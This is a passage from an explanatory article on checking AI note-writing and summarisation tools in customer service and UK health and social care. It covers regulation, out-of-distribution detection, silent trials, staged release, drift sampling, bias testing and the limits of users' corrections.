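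This was a change from version 2 of NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, which had said that summarising with generative AI was likely to make a product a medical device. NHS England published version 3 on the same day as the regulator's guidance. The Royal College of Physicians objected to the change in *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision*. A month later, Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, reported that the patients' body Healthwatch England had found both kinds of error. Twenty-seven AI scribes were in use.

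The decision leaves more of the checking to the organisations that buy the tools. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter sent jointly with the regulator, tells hospital boards to make sure that users review every output, staff know how to report incidents and someone monitors the risks continuously. It sets no maximum error rate, so each hospital needs its own release rule.

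### What to do after a failure

The broadband company has four options for the contractor's calls, and it can combine them.

The organisation can release the model for its own calls only. The software should enforce this by not offering summaries of the contractor's calls, because a written rule would leave the decision to each agent. CASCAIDr reports that in many councils social workers decide for themselves when to use the tools.

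The company can add varied training data, such as the contractor's calls with carefully written summaries. If speech recognition is the cause, training on noisy transcripts may help. It then has to apply the whole rule again on new calls, because the model may have become worse at broadband calls while improving on the contractor's.

It can return to the prompted base model for these calls if that model meets the same limits. This looks unpromising in the example because the base model gets fewer of the contractor's calls fully right than the tuned model, though the base model might make fewer severe errors.

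Finally, it can have people write the notes for unfamiliar calls. The telephone system records who took each call, so the contractor's calls are easy to pick out. Unplanned changes, such as a sudden run of calls about a fault in a new app, are harder to recognise.

### Detecting unfamiliar calls

A model's confidence in its summary is a poor way to detect failure. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, fine-tuned Pegasus, an old summarisation model, on BBC news and then gave it other kinds of text. For some CNN articles it wrote only "All images are copyrighted", yet on the whole it was more confident about articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail* than about BBC articles.

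The researchers instead measured how far a new text lies from the training texts. Averaging the model's embeddings of all the tokens in a text gives one list of numbers, *z*, for the whole text. The researchers calculated *z* for 10,000 training articles and recorded the mean μ and the covariance Σ, which describes how widely the values spread and how they vary together. They did the same for 10,000 ordinary web pages, which gave μ₀ and Σ₀. The score *R* is the distance from the training articles minus the distance from the web pages:

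$$R(z)=(z-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)-(z-\mu_0)^{\top}\Sigma_0^{-1}(z-\mu_0)$$

If each text were represented by a single number instead of a long list, each distance would be the squared difference from the mean divided by the variance. Suppose training calls average 10 with a standard deviation of 2, and general text averages 20 with a standard deviation of 5. A new call at 11 gets a score of (1/2)² − (9/5)² = −3.0, so it looks like the training calls. A call at 16 gets (6/2)² − (4/5)² = 8.4, so it looks unfamiliar. The researchers calculated a second score similarly from the model's summary.

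The table shows how often each method ranked a random text from another source as less familiar than a random BBC article. Guessing would give 0.50.

| Method | CNN and *Daily Mail* | 38 news publications | Reddit posts | SAMSum chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance of the text | 0.83 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Distance of the summary | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Model's lack of confidence | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
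| Entailment model | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.74 |

Chats are very different from news, so the near-perfect scores for chats are less impressive than they look. The difference between the contractor's calls and the company's own is more like the difference between two newspapers, for which the scores were lower. Ren and colleagues expected the method to work for models built like today's large language models, but they tested it only on an older design.

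Unfamiliar calls don't always get bad summaries, so the researchers also had crowdworkers rate 100 summaries from each of four datasets. They compared the ratings with each score using Kendall's tau, which is 0 when two rankings are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. The model's confidence had a tau of 0.26 on BBC articles but only 0.07 on SAMSum chats. The summary's distance had a tau of 0.39 across all four datasets but only 0.05 within the BBC articles. Distance can therefore identify a kind of text that the model handles badly, but not the bad summaries among familiar texts. Combining distance and confidence gave a tau of 0.42 across the four datasets, slightly better than an entailment model alone (0.38).

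The company still has to choose a threshold for flagging calls. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 calls are unfamiliar, and that the detector catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Staff then write notes for 400 unfamiliar calls and 475 ordinary ones, and 100 unfamiliar calls still get a machine summary. Before relying on the detector, the company should check that the model's summaries of flagged calls are worse than its summaries of other calls.

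### Silent trials and staged release

In a silent trial, the model summarises live calls but only reviewers see the summaries, and agents write their notes as before. The trial exposes the model to current products and the real speech recogniser, and a bad summary can't harm a customer. It also shows how many calls the detector would send to people. The company applies the release rule to a sample of the summaries, checking them against the transcript or recording. The agents' notes are a poor standard because they may leave out more than the model does.

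A silent trial can't show whether agents will catch the model's errors or trust it too readily. For that, the company has to release the model to a few teams first. Airbnb's team gave its note-writing system to pilot sites and compared them with all its other sites, from three months before the release to one month after it. Agents' experience and shifts varied too much for a randomised test, so the researchers used a method called difference-in-differences:

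$$\text{Effect}=(\text{pilot}_{\text{after}}-\text{pilot}_{\text{before}})-(\text{others}_{\text{after}}-\text{others}_{\text{before}})$$

Suppose the average time per case falls from 20.0 to 19.0 minutes at the pilot sites and from 20.5 to 20.1 minutes elsewhere. The effect is a reduction of 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6 minutes, or 3% of the pilot sites' original time. Airbnb's reduction was also 3%, and up to 9% for the most complex cases. The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the system.

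Time saved is a poor measure of errors, but the company could apply the same calculation to the share of customers who ring again within a week. That share should rise if the notes omit promises to call back.

### Sampling for drift

A model that passes its tests may fail months later because customers ask about new products or the supplier updates the speech recogniser or the language model. The company should therefore repeat its tests after every update, so it needs to know when updates happen. In their letter, NHS England and the regulator advise hospitals to secure contractual rights to monitor performance and manage changes, including model updates.

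Between updates, reviewers can check a random sample of summaries each month. Suppose the company has released the model for broadband and television calls, where about 1% of summaries have a severe error, and reviewers investigate if they find four or more severe errors in a monthly sample of 100. If the true rate is still 1%, they will investigate unnecessarily in about 2% of months. If it has risen to 5%, they have a 74% chance of investigating in the first month and a 93% chance within two months. If it has risen to 3%, they will miss the rise in the first month about 65% of the time. Each kind of call needs its own sample.

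Some faults show up only when reviewers compare many summaries. According to LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women’s health needs in social care*, language models that summarised case notes used words such as "disabled" and "complex" significantly more often for men than for women. The models were also more likely to leave out women's needs or describe them as less serious. Reviewers can test for this bias by changing only the person's gender in a transcript and comparing the two summaries.

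### Why users' corrections are a weak signal

Counting the corrections that agents already make is not a reliable substitute for paid review, because the count depends on how carefully agents check. Suppose 5% of the summaries at one site are faulty and agents correct 80% of these, while at another site 20% are faulty and hurried agents correct 10% of these. Agents then correct 4% of all summaries at the first site and 2% at the second, although the second site's fault rate is four times as high.

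The Ada Lovelace Institute's study shows how widely checking can vary. The researchers held 39 interviews in 2025, mostly with social workers in England and Scotland. In CELCIS's webinar *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, held the day the study was published, the researcher Oliver Bruff reported that some social workers checked drafts line by line and saved no time. Others spent two minutes looking for obvious errors before pasting the text into the council's system.

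Some of the errors were serious. One draft record described symptoms of suicidal ideation that nobody had mentioned in the conversation, and the social worker removed the passage before filing the record. Other drafts had wrong names, or described pets instead of the arguments at home that were distressing a child. Nobody said that errors had reached their own final records, but some had seen possible errors in their colleagues' records, which suggests that people overestimate how well they check their own work.

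Airbnb's team found that some edits didn't correct errors but expressed an agent's personal preference or suited only one case. Before training on edits, the team had a language model check each edited note for correctness and completeness, and people checked a sample. The team used a pair of original and edited notes only if the edited version was clearly better. Edits can also leave omissions uncorrected, because an agent who has forgotten a promise won't notice that it is missing from the note.

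The study involved commercial tools, including Magic Notes and Microsoft Copilot, and didn't compare fine-tuned models with their base models, so it can't show whether fine-tuning caused any of these errors. It also can't show how often they occur. Most councils couldn't say how often either, because their evaluations focused on efficiency. CASCAIDr lists hours saved, assessments completed, visits per worker and waiting lists among their measures.

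Dumfries and Galloway council is one example. Stephen Morgan, who runs its social work, told the webinar that the council first tried Magic Notes in its adult protection team, partly because that team's work is complex. Staff saved up to nine hours a week on average and reported feeling better, and the council then extended the tool to all its social work. Morgan requires staff to edit every note, and managers check that the records are personal to each family. The reasons he gave for extending the tool were time saved and staff wellbeing, not a count of errors.

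Bruff said that councils often buy these tools because they are short of staff and money, so they have a strong reason to measure time saved. Some councils carried out much broader evaluations and asked people with experience of care what they thought of the tools. Others wanted to do the same but couldn't afford it.
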